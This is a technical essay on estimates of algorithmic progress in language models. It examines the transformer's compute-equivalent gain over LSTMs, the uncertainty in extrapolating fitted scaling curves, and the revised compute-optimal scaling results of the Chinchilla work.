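To estimate the transformer's contribution, the team multiplied the predicted loss by a constant between 0 and 1 for transformers only. The data contained 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks such as LSTMs. In the best fit, being a transformer lowered the reducible loss by 5.4%, with a 90% interval of 3.8% to 6.9%. The team then calculated how much smaller a transformer and its training set could be while still matching the predicted loss of the older kind of model.

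The compute-equivalent gain is 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, and 8.4 at 10²² FLOP, with an interval of 4.2 to 19.5. The preprint's estimate at the larger scale was 7.2. In this fit, loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so even this small cut in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. The cut in loss and the compute gain together imply a scaling exponent of about 0.025. If the exponent were twice as large, the same cut would be equivalent to only a threefold increase in compute.

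On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's 9.6-fold gain is 23% of the total gain of roughly 20,000-fold, or about two years of progress out of nine. Without the transformer, the total gain is about 2,300-fold, or 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate a 9.6-fold gain takes 2.6 years. The uncertainty in the overall rate matters far more. The same gain equals six years of progress if the halving time is 22 months, and less than seven months if the halving time is two months.

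Ho and colleagues tried to measure the background rate directly by fitting only the non-transformer models. The 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, where a negative value means that methods were getting worse. The data are therefore insufficient to determine how fast language modelling was improving without the transformer, which must be known to test for a step change.

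The formula also gives transformers and older networks the same exponents, so it can represent two nearly parallel lines but not the diverging ones that Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments. The small rise from 8.4 to 9.6 over a thousandfold increase in compute is therefore largely due to the choice of formula. When the team added the transformer term to their other formulas, most gave similar gains, but three gave notably larger ones.

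Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho's team attributes a 60-fold gain to the change from LSTMs to transformers, and they describe their own extrapolated figure of about 77 as slightly larger. But 60 is above the upper end of the interval Ho's team reports, which is 34.5 in the final paper and 45.7 in the preprint. The 60-fold figure probably comes from a sentence where Ho's team quotes Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold saving in translation, which was measured on a different task and against a system three years older. The extrapolated figure of 77 is eight times the estimate Ho's team actually made.

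### Compute-optimal scaling: 8 to 16 months, later revised

Ho and colleagues calculated the value of compute-optimal scaling from the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws, not from the published models. They calculated how much compute the newer recipe needs to reach the best loss available under the older one. The preprint reports a two- to fourfold saving in compute for the largest models of the time. With required compute halving every eight months, that equals the 8 to 16 months of progress that Epoch AI reported in its March 2024 summary.

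The final version gives a much smaller saving, from 1.25-fold at GPT-2 scale to 1.6-fold at PaLM scale, which equals about three to five months at the same pace. The often-quoted 8 to 16 months comes from a calculation that has since been revised.

### A test for faster and slower periods

To check whether the pace changed, the team fitted separate rates before and after a cutoff, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The median rate was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017 and slight for the other years.

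A sudden gain soon after the transformer appeared in mid-2017 could produce this pattern. A cutoff at the start of 2017 places the whole gain in the later period, while later cutoffs place some or all of it in the earlier one. But the data before 2017 are sparse, so the slow early rate is based on few models. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and say their test has too little statistical power to rule out a weaker one. They also warn that their model cannot reliably measure progress over short periods or the significance of single innovations, for which experiments are better suited. This limitation also applies to their own figure for the transformer.

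### Whitfill's objection: methods and resources go together

The time terms assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this is hard to believe and that differences in developers' methods can bias the estimate. A developer with more money for data and compute may also have better engineers. If so, the fit attributes some of the improvement from better methods to data and compute.

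An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that doubling either compute or the efficiency of methods always lowers the loss by 0.1. A small and a large laboratory each train one model a year. From the first year to the second, both quadruple their compute and double the efficiency of their methods. The large laboratory has the more efficient methods in case A and the less efficient ones in case B.

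| Model | Compute | Efficiency, case A | Loss, case A | Efficiency, case B | Loss, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory, year 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Large laboratory, year 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Small laboratory, year 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Large laboratory, year 2 | 16 | 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.6 |

An analyst knows only the date, the compute and the loss. In case A, the two models trained with 4 units of compute are a year apart but have the same loss, so methods seem not to have improved. All four models exactly fit a formula in which each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.15 and time has no effect.

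In case B, using four times as much compute seems to lower the loss by only 0.1 among models from the same year, or 0.05 per doubling. The two models that used 4 units of compute differ by 0.2, which at that rate equals the effect of four doublings. The analyst concludes that methods improved 16-fold in a year, and the formula again fits perfectly. The true improvement is twofold in both cases, and no amount of data of this kind would correct either answer.

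Whitfill proves, under mild assumptions, that the fit understates progress if developers with better methods also use more data, and overstates it if they use less. The second pattern is also possible because a developer with better methods may be able to release the leading model without an enormous dataset. To gauge the possible bias, Whitfill simulated the fit using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho's study. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between methods and data, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much the simulation assumes developers differ, and Whitfill advises against taking these figures too literally.

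The note also contains a rough argument that Ho's team overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Experiments that keep methods fixed give a data exponent of around 0.37, while the fit to published models gives around 0.04, and the rate of progress is divided by that exponent. Because the rate compounds, correcting it would reduce the total by far more than a factor of nine. A halving time of eight months would become six years, and the saving over nine years would shrink from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

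A correction that large is hard to accept because direct experiments find a larger gain from the transformer alone. As Whitfill acknowledges, the two exponents may also differ for other reasons. For instance, the experimental exponent is calculated after subtracting a substantial irreducible loss, whereas Ho and colleagues set that loss to zero in their main formula, which by itself makes loss appear to fall more slowly. They also tested a version with an irreducible loss and found similar exponents, but the fitted irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was again zero. Whitfill's objection is better treated as a reason to distrust the estimate's precision than as a replacement for the estimate.

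### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly use scores on practical tests instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Ho, combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and estimates capability and difficulty from the scores. According to Epoch AI's summary, the main estimate from this scale is that training efficiency rises sixfold a year, with intervals ranging from twofold to 50-fold across model families. A simpler regression gives 20-fold. A direct search for later models that match earlier ones gives a central value of tenfold, with individual cases between twofold and 400-fold.

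The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published one of the fastest estimates. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. The median across capability levels is a factor of 16 a year. Despite the 60× in the title, Scher's overall estimate for the next year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

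*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a slower rate of improvement in methods, about 3.5-fold a year. It measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. Models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families share nearly the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. This avoids much of the problem in Whitfill's earlier note. The time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, with some levelling off at the top. The paper combines that relationship with the growth of time horizons and compute over the years to reach its estimate. The evidence on the effect of compute comes from only two families.

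Some of the agreement between studies is weaker than it looks. The February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Ho's halving time of eight months alongside a figure of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a price-based estimate of threefold a year. The last two correspond to halving times of about six and seven and a half months. But Amodei's figure is a guess, and the price-based estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

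*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a price-based estimate of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The estimate relies on two tests and a small set of open models over a short period. Before any correction for hardware and other factors, the price of a fixed capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

The last column of the table shows how long a tenfold gain takes at each central rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer produced a gain of about this size.

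| Estimate | Yardstick | Yearly factor | Range | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three text collections | 3 | 1.5–64 | 25 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5 | 2–40 | 22 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main fit | Combined score on 38 tests | 6 | 2–50 | 15 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct search | Combined score on 38 tests | 10 | 2–400 | 12 months |
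| MIRI, median | Level of capability | 16 | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 | 10 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open models | 3.22 | 1.54–6.75 | 24 months |

The higher figures do not prove that progress has accelerated since 2023. Test scores reflect some gains from training after pretraining, which Ho's 2024 study excludes, and developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests. Better data also contribute to all the estimates. In an Epoch AI comparison, the open model gpt-oss-20b, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year. A rate of several times a year is plausible, but the studies do not support a single number in that range.

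### Why these studies cannot show a step

Most of these estimates assume a constant yearly rate of efficiency growth, as does Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for vision. If efficiency had not changed for four years and then jumped 80-fold, such a fit would still give threefold growth a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker likewise assume steady growth in time horizons and compute. Ho and colleagues' transformer term allows a jump, but only for a change they picked in advance.

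Inconsistencies in the data can also be larger than the expected jump. At a loss of 3, a 5.4% reduction in loss lowers perplexity by about 15%. Ho and colleagues report that switching from whole words to word fragments lowered the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30%, and that cleaning the test text differently can change perplexity by about 10%. Developers adopted word fragments around the same time as transformers, so part of the transformer's apparent gain may come from a change in how people measured perplexity.

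Looking for models that match an earlier one's performance avoids assuming smooth growth, but it leaves very few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. That rate is not credible, but a real sudden gain would look much the same in these data. The time-horizon series begins in 2019, after the transformer was introduced.

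Gundlach and colleagues raise another difficulty. Because training compute has grown steadily, a single gain that depends on scale would appear in a fit over time as a series of yearly improvements. Distinguishing this from a real succession of new methods requires training the old and new networks at several scales, on the same data and with the same evaluation.

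## Training LSTMs and transformers side by side

Researchers have trained LSTMs and transformers side by side at several scales, on text and on speech, and in both fields the transformer's advantage grew with compute. In the best-known estimate, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 2023 the change from LSTMs to transformers had improved efficiency by a factor of 352. This figure is an extrapolation, because their largest training runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 2023 frontier run. The gains they measured directly were factors of 7.9 and 29.

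### How the two networks process a text

An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the cell state, in a fixed number of values. At each token it computes a candidate update z and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each value survives. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, use a common version in which a single gate f sets both how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add:

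c_new = f × c_old + (1 − f) × z

h = o × tanh(c_new)

A second gate, o, controls how much of the cell state c goes into the output h. The network uses h to predict the next token and to help set the gates at the next step.

With the forget gate f at 0.99, about 37% of a stored value is left after 100 tokens, compared with about 0.003% at 0.9. An LSTM can therefore learn to retain a fact for a long time, but its summary of the text is no larger after 10,000 tokens than after ten, so new information has to displace old.

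A transformer keeps a record of every token in the passage. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. A small network then processes each token separately, and the procedure repeats over many layers. If a character's name appears 800 tokens before it is needed again, attention can retrieve it in one operation, while an LSTM has to preserve it through 800 updates.

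A transformer layer needs more computation per token than an LSTM layer of the same width. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, count the multiplications per token. For a layer of width u, where u is the number of values representing each token, an LSTM needs about 8u², regardless of the passage's length. A transformer layer needs about 12u² + 2nu, where n is the number of tokens it can attend to. At a width of 1,000, the LSTM layer needs 8 million multiplications, while the transformer layer needs 14 million with 1,000 tokens of context and 24 million with 6,000. If a transformer reaches a given loss with fewer operations, it must therefore be learning more per operation.

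### Fewer operations and less time

Transformers also train faster on parallel hardware, because the whole passage is available from the start and a transformer can process all its tokens at once. An LSTM has to process them in order, since each state depends on the one before. A 1,024-token passage takes 1,024 sequential steps, and most of a modern chip may sit idle during each one. Both models generate text one token at a time, and here the LSTM has an advantage because its time per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

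Compute-equivalent gain leaves out this advantage because FLOP counts ignore idle hardware. Danieli and his co-authors at Apple have shown how large the advantage can be. Their method treats an LSTM's states at all L positions as the unknowns in a system of L equations. It guesses every state, then corrects all the guesses together using Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated approximation. Each correction takes about log₂ L parallel rounds, or ten for a passage of 1,024 tokens, and three corrections were enough in their tests.

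This takes slightly more FLOP, yet it ran up to 665 times faster than a naive step-by-step implementation. Developers who dropped LSTMs after 2017 saved both FLOP and time, and the time savings may have mattered more to them at first because they could run larger experiments in the same number of days. The gains in the rest of this section are measured only in FLOP.

### Early comparisons on text and speech

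*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper led by Jared Kaplan, includes an early comparison of LSTMs and transformers on text. The team trained both on the same web pages, with 1,024 tokens of context, and plotted loss against the number of parameters. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but were worse on later tokens. That fits the difference in design, since attention helps little when there are few earlier tokens to draw on. The comparison doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, because the team matched the models by parameters and trained them almost until they stopped improving, regardless of how much compute that took.

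Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon, plotted loss against compute for LSTMs and transformers trained on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next moments of audio. The two kinds of network had the same input and output stages and differed only in the middle. Both curves levelled off at the same irreducible loss, 0.306, but the transformer curve was steeper, with a scaling exponent of 0.197 compared with 0.167 for LSTMs. To halve the reducible loss, an LSTM needed 63.5 times more compute and a transformer 33.7 times.

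The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake it as models grew. With these exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's relative efficiency by about three, which is a modest scale-dependent gain. The result doesn't transfer directly to language, because the models predicted sound and the loss was the average absolute error in the predicted signal.

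### The MIT experiments on text

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million on C4, a standard collection of web text. The networks' widths ranged from 32 to 256. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before reaching the best loss for its compute. They then took the lowest losses at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to each architecture.

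The estimate depends heavily on how good the LSTMs were. The team used a plain LSTM of the kind available before transformers and took most of its settings from a careful 2017 study by Gábor Melis and colleagues. They used a single layer because it beat two layers at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried. Unlike the 2017 study, they did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. They had plentiful web text, and removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

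The team trained both architectures with the same tokenizer and modern optimiser, and tuned them equally. For each one, they searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes and fitted a trend to predict it at the others. Using up-to-date training for the older LSTM architecture removes one common source of unfairness.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny amount even by 2017 standards. Extending the fitted curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77 times. Extending them to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a frontier budget for 2023, gives a gain of 352 times for the change from LSTMs to "Kaplan" transformers, which use 2017 components and balance model size and data as OpenAI recommended in 2020. Compute-optimal scaling and smaller improvements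 contribute another factor of about 9.5, for a total of 3,360.

These figures come from the revised version of November 2026. The first version, a year earlier, gave a total of 6,930, and many commentaries still quote its numbers. MIT FutureTech, which produced the paper, wrote in its summary of the first version that two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and compute-optimal scaling, account for 91% of all gains at the 2025 frontier. That percentage is a share of the logarithm of the total.

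| Gain over the LSTM | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Transformer, extrapolated to 2017 budgets | 91 | 77 |
| Kaplan transformer, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 725 | 352 |
| All changes together, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The measured gains rose a little between the versions, while the extrapolated gains fell, in two cases by half. Small changes in a fit affect estimates far from the data much more than estimates near it.

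### The gain worked out from the fitted curves

The fits for the LSTM and for a transformer with modern components are:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the LSTM formula gives a loss of 3.21 and the transformer formula gives 2.66. As with the invented curves in the first section, the gain depends on which model's budget is fixed. The transformer needs 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the LSTM's 3.21, which is 364 times less than the LSTM's budget. The LSTM needs 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the transformer's 2.66, which is 3,600 times the transformer's budget.

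Setting the two losses equal gives a formula for each case:

gain with the LSTM's budget fixed at C = C^0.28 / 4,175

gain with the transformer's budget fixed at C = C^0.39 / 106,000

| Fixed budget (FLOP) | LSTM's budget fixed | Transformer's budget fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 94 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 364 | 3,600 |

(The table uses unrounded exponents.) Both columns describe the same pair of curves. They differ by a factor of two at the scale of the experiments and by a factor of ten at 2023 compute budgets, because the second column follows the LSTM's flatter curve to much larger amounts of compute. The second column is more useful for a developer in 2023 who has a fixed compute budget and wants to know how much compute an equally good LSTM would have needed. The first is more useful for someone who already has an LSTM and wants to know how little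 compute a transformer would need to match it.

The 364 in the table is close to the published 352 only by coincidence. The published figure is for the older, Kaplan-scaled transformer, and it fits that transformer's curve only if the transformer's budget is held fixed. By the same convention, the modern transformer's gain is the 3,600 in the last column, near the published total of 3,360. Fixing the LSTM's budget instead would give a total of a few hundred from the same experiments. Comparisons between the published total and the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues therefore depend on which budget is fixed, which few commentaries mention.

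The convention also affects the estimate for 2017. Counting back from 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at 4.1-fold growth a year gives a large 2017 budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that scale, the curves for the modern transformer give a gain of 34-fold if the LSTM's budget is fixed and 134-fold if the transformer's is, compared with the published 77-fold. Gundlach's team quotes Sanderson and colleagues' estimate as 20- to 50-fold at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fitted curves agree with that estimate if the LSTM's budget is fixed, giving 49-fold, but give more than 200-fold if the transformer's is fixed.

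### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments end at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching a 2023 budget means extending the fitted lines by five orders of magnitude. The fitted losses at 10¹⁷ FLOP are 4.2 for the transformer and 4.8 for the LSTM, compared with predicted losses of 2.7 and 3.2 at the 2023 budget. Nobody has checked whether a plain LSTM continues to follow its fitted line over that range.

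A small error in the slope can change the estimated gain severalfold. Suppose the LSTM's curve still passes through its fitted loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP and the transformer's budget stays at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Raising the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.072 reduces the gain from 3,600 to about 900, while lowering it to 0.062 increases the gain to about 18,000. If the LSTM's exponent equals the transformer's, the lines are parallel and the gain is about 14 at every scale.

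The revised paper's sensitivity ranges for the 2023 estimate are similarly wide. One method gives 485 to 35,860, and another gives 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range still supports a gain in the hundreds or more, but the wider one is too broad to distinguish a useful improvement from a revolutionary one. The extrapolation to 2017 is much safer because it covers only one or two orders of magnitude.

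The irreducible loss is one source of this uncertainty. When Gundlach's team let it vary between 1.3 and 2.2, the best fits for the LSTM and both kinds of transformer were all close to 1.9, which is reassuring. But every measured loss is at least about 2 above that value, so the data provide little evidence of how the curves bend near it.

Other studies give some support to the transformer's exponent. Tomer Porian and colleagues used the same tokenizer on slightly different data and found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106. DeepMind's 2022 study of compute-optimal scaling found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. There is hardly anything to compare the LSTM's exponent with because, as Gundlach's team notes, few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale.

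The difference in depth raises a further doubt about the comparison. The transformers grew from two layers at a width of 32 to 16 layers at a width of 256, while the LSTM always had one layer. By Droppo and Elibol's formula, an LSTM layer of 256 units has only about half a million parameters, so nearly all the parameters of the largest LSTM are in the table that represents the vocabulary. A single layer was the right choice at these sizes, but it would not be at larger ones. In the speech experiments, LSTMs worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width, which means eight layers at a width of 2,048. A straight line through the results for one-layer networks may underestimate what such an LSTM could do.

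Context length could bias the result in either direction. All passages in the experiments were 128 tokens long, and transformers gain most on later tokens, so longer passages might have shown a larger gap. However, the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time. This saves compute and makes training more stable, but it gives the LSTM little opportunity to learn longer connections, so the measured gap may be too large.

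Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might find "golden" settings that reduce the differences they measured or even change the slopes. In a similar case, researchers long believed that SGD, the simplest optimiser, was inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but nobody has made a comparable effort for the plain LSTM. An eight- to 30-fold advantage at small scale is too large for ordinary tuning to remove easily, but tuning might remove the difference between exponents of 0.067 and 0.075.

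### Does architecture change the scaling exponent?

If all architectures had the same exponent, the lines would be parallel and most of the extrapolated gain would disappear. Several large studies seem to support equal exponents. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech on increasingly large datasets, using about 50 years of GPU time. They enlarged the models along with the data and kept the best model at each step. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 depending on the field. Within a field, a better architecture or optimiser lowered the error curve without making it steeper.

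That work came too early to include transformers, but *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) covered them. Its translation models had about 300 million parameters and were trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs. The designs included a standard transformer and a hybrid that read the source sentence with a transformer and wrote the translation with an LSTM. A single data-scaling exponent fitted both designs, and this result held for English to German and Chinese to English.

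The gain, measured in data instead of compute, is therefore independent of scale, since adding data in a constant proportion makes up for the weaker design. Bansal and colleagues don't know whether the finding holds for very different classes of architecture. Their hybrid is not a strong test, because half of it is a transformer and the LSTM half can access the source sentence throughout.

Their result and Gundlach's can both be right, because one measures loss against data and the other against compute. In the usual formula, which has separate terms for model size and data, the best achievable loss falls with compute at an exponent of αβ/(α + β), where α is the exponent for size and β the one for data. DeepMind's fitted values of 0.34 and 0.28 give 0.154. An architecture with the same β but an α of only 0.18, because it makes poorer use of extra parameters, would have a compute exponent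 of 0.110. That is lower by about the same proportion as Gundlach's exponent for the LSTM is below the transformer's. An experiment that increases only the data, at a fixed model size, would not reveal this difference.

This would also fit the LSTM's design. A larger LSTM has a larger summary but must still compress the whole past into it, whereas a larger transformer can look up earlier tokens in more ways. Kaplan's team found that larger transformers improved more steeply from the beginning of a passage to its end. The explanation remains a conjecture because nobody has measured α and β separately for plain LSTMs on modern web text.

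Other work also suggests that slopes differ between architectures. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures, including standard transformers, mixture-of-experts models, more efficient forms of attention and networks without attention. They found that architectures scale differently and that the best one at one size may not be the best at another.

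By contrast, Liu and Gore (2026) propose in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models, and that details of the architecture change only the coefficients. In their account, the loss due to limited width is inversely proportional to width, and the loss due to limited depth is inversely proportional to depth because a transformer's layers act like an ensemble whose errors average out. They describe current models as one "universality class", a term from physics for systems that share the same exponents despite different details, and suggest that better classes may exist. On this view, improvements to the transformer should give parallel lines, while a different kind of network could still have a different slope.

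Gundlach's results fit that pattern. Transformers with 2017 components and those with modern ones had nearly the same exponent, as did transformers trained with different optimisers. Only the LSTM had a clearly different exponent. A fair comparison also requires training the LSTM and the transformer on the same data, as in these experiments, because *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that changing the input data strongly affects the exponent.

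### Recurrent networks that keep up with transformers

Since 2024, several teams have returned to recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. Their results would be surprising if recurrence itself made networks hundreds of times less efficient than transformers. In *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) simplified the LSTM to a version that has fewer parameters and trains fully in parallel. They report performance that rivals that of transformers on a range of tasks.

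*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers, at many levels of training compute, with the xLSTM, an extended LSTM from 2024 whose designers include Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. At every level in the study, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer, and the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer. The original LSTM did worst on long contexts, but the xLSTM's advantage grew with context length because its compute rises only in proportion to length, while the compute for attention rises with the square of length.

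The 7-billion-parameter LSTM that Danieli and colleagues trained with their parallel method is the closest thing to a direct test of the extrapolation. They also trained a transformer of nearly the same size on the same text, dividing compute between model size and data as DeepMind recommended in 2022. The LSTM reached a slightly better perplexity, 9.16 compared with 9.55 for the transformer. At about 20 tokens per parameter, each run took roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Gundlach's curves imply that a plain LSTM would need around 2,600 times as much compute to match a modern transformer trained with that budget.

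The Apple team modified the LSTM used in this test. To make the parallel method practical, they let each memory value depend only on its own past and left the mixing of values to other layers. They also put the LSTM in place of attention inside a modern transformer's framework and added two components from Mamba, a newer recurrent design. A current version of Mamba did better than both the LSTM and the transformer, with a perplexity of 8.62. The transformer may also have been tuned less carefully than the team's own models, and it still beat the LSTM on some tests of language understanding, including a standard test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, where it scored 61.5% to the LSTM's 57.7%.

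Results on artificial tasks vary even more. In one task, the model has to track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. A single LSTM layer solved it perfectly, while a single attention layer scored 53%, close to guessing. On this task, the transformer has no compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM.

The 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains are sound measurements of what a developer saved at small scale by replacing a well-tuned older LSTM with a transformer. Results with newer recurrent networks cast doubt on whether attention alone explains the hundreds- or thousandfold gain at larger scales. Much of that gain probably comes from deep stacks of layers that train reliably, separate networks for mixing information within each token, and designs that keep parallel hardware busy, all of which arrived with the transformer or later. LSTMs with these features keep up with transformers, at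 least up to 7 billion parameters.

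## Compute-optimal scaling: a gain calculated from fitted loss curves

Compute-optimal scaling, DeepMind's 2022 correction of OpenAI's advice on how to split compute between parameters and data, improved a training recipe rather than an architecture. Efficiency studies still count it because it lets developers reach the same loss with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, include this split in their definition of an "algorithm".

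The estimated gain for 2023 is 3.7. This figure was calculated from fitted curves; nobody measured it by training models both ways at that scale. It changes severalfold depending on the constants in the formula and on assumptions about what developers were doing before 2022.

### Two rules for dividing a budget

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling N halves the D that a fixed compute budget allows. A budget of 10²¹ FLOP can train a model of 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. Loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a very small model cannot make full use of the text and a very large one is trained on too little of it.

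OpenAI's 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By this rule, a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times more text. The paper based this on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It noted that the laws had to break down by around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because the predicted loss there fell below what so little text should allow.

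Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, varied the model size within each, and located the bottom of the resulting curve. The exponent was 0.49.
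3. They fitted a formula for loss in terms of N and D to all the runs and solved it for the best split. The exponent was 0.46.

All three results mean that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally. With 100 times more compute, a developer should use roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text. At the compute budgets of interest, the ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

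### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann's team tested the new rule at large scale by comparing two models trained with the same compute, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher, DeepMind's existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every evaluation. It predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of documents, and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse on four.

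Chinchilla also had a better optimiser than Gopher and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. The team's smaller experiments showed that the optimiser changes alone lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which raises the chance that the text included some test material. These differences are unlikely to account for such a broad advantage, but they make it hard to convert the result into a multiple of compute. The team had only these two comparable runs at large scale and did not train a larger Gopher to find out when it would match Chinchilla.

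"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also compared the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, using a 4.74-billion-parameter model for the 2020 rule and a 2.80-billion-parameter model for its own. The smaller model reached a lower loss. But by the corrected formula discussed below, the losses should differ by only about 0.01, equivalent to roughly 10% of the compute.

### Why the first rule was wrong

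Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, as training proceeds. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through a run did not yet reflect the benefit of a low learning rate.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected one feature of the method after another. These are their exponents for model size on a collection of web text:

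| Training method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned to each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

OpenAI had left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That layer used about 10% of the total compute in the largest models and about 90% in the smallest. The warmup, during which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models had to train longer than they should have to complete it. OpenAI also processed about half a million tokens between updates to a model's weights, so the small models were updated only a few hundred times.

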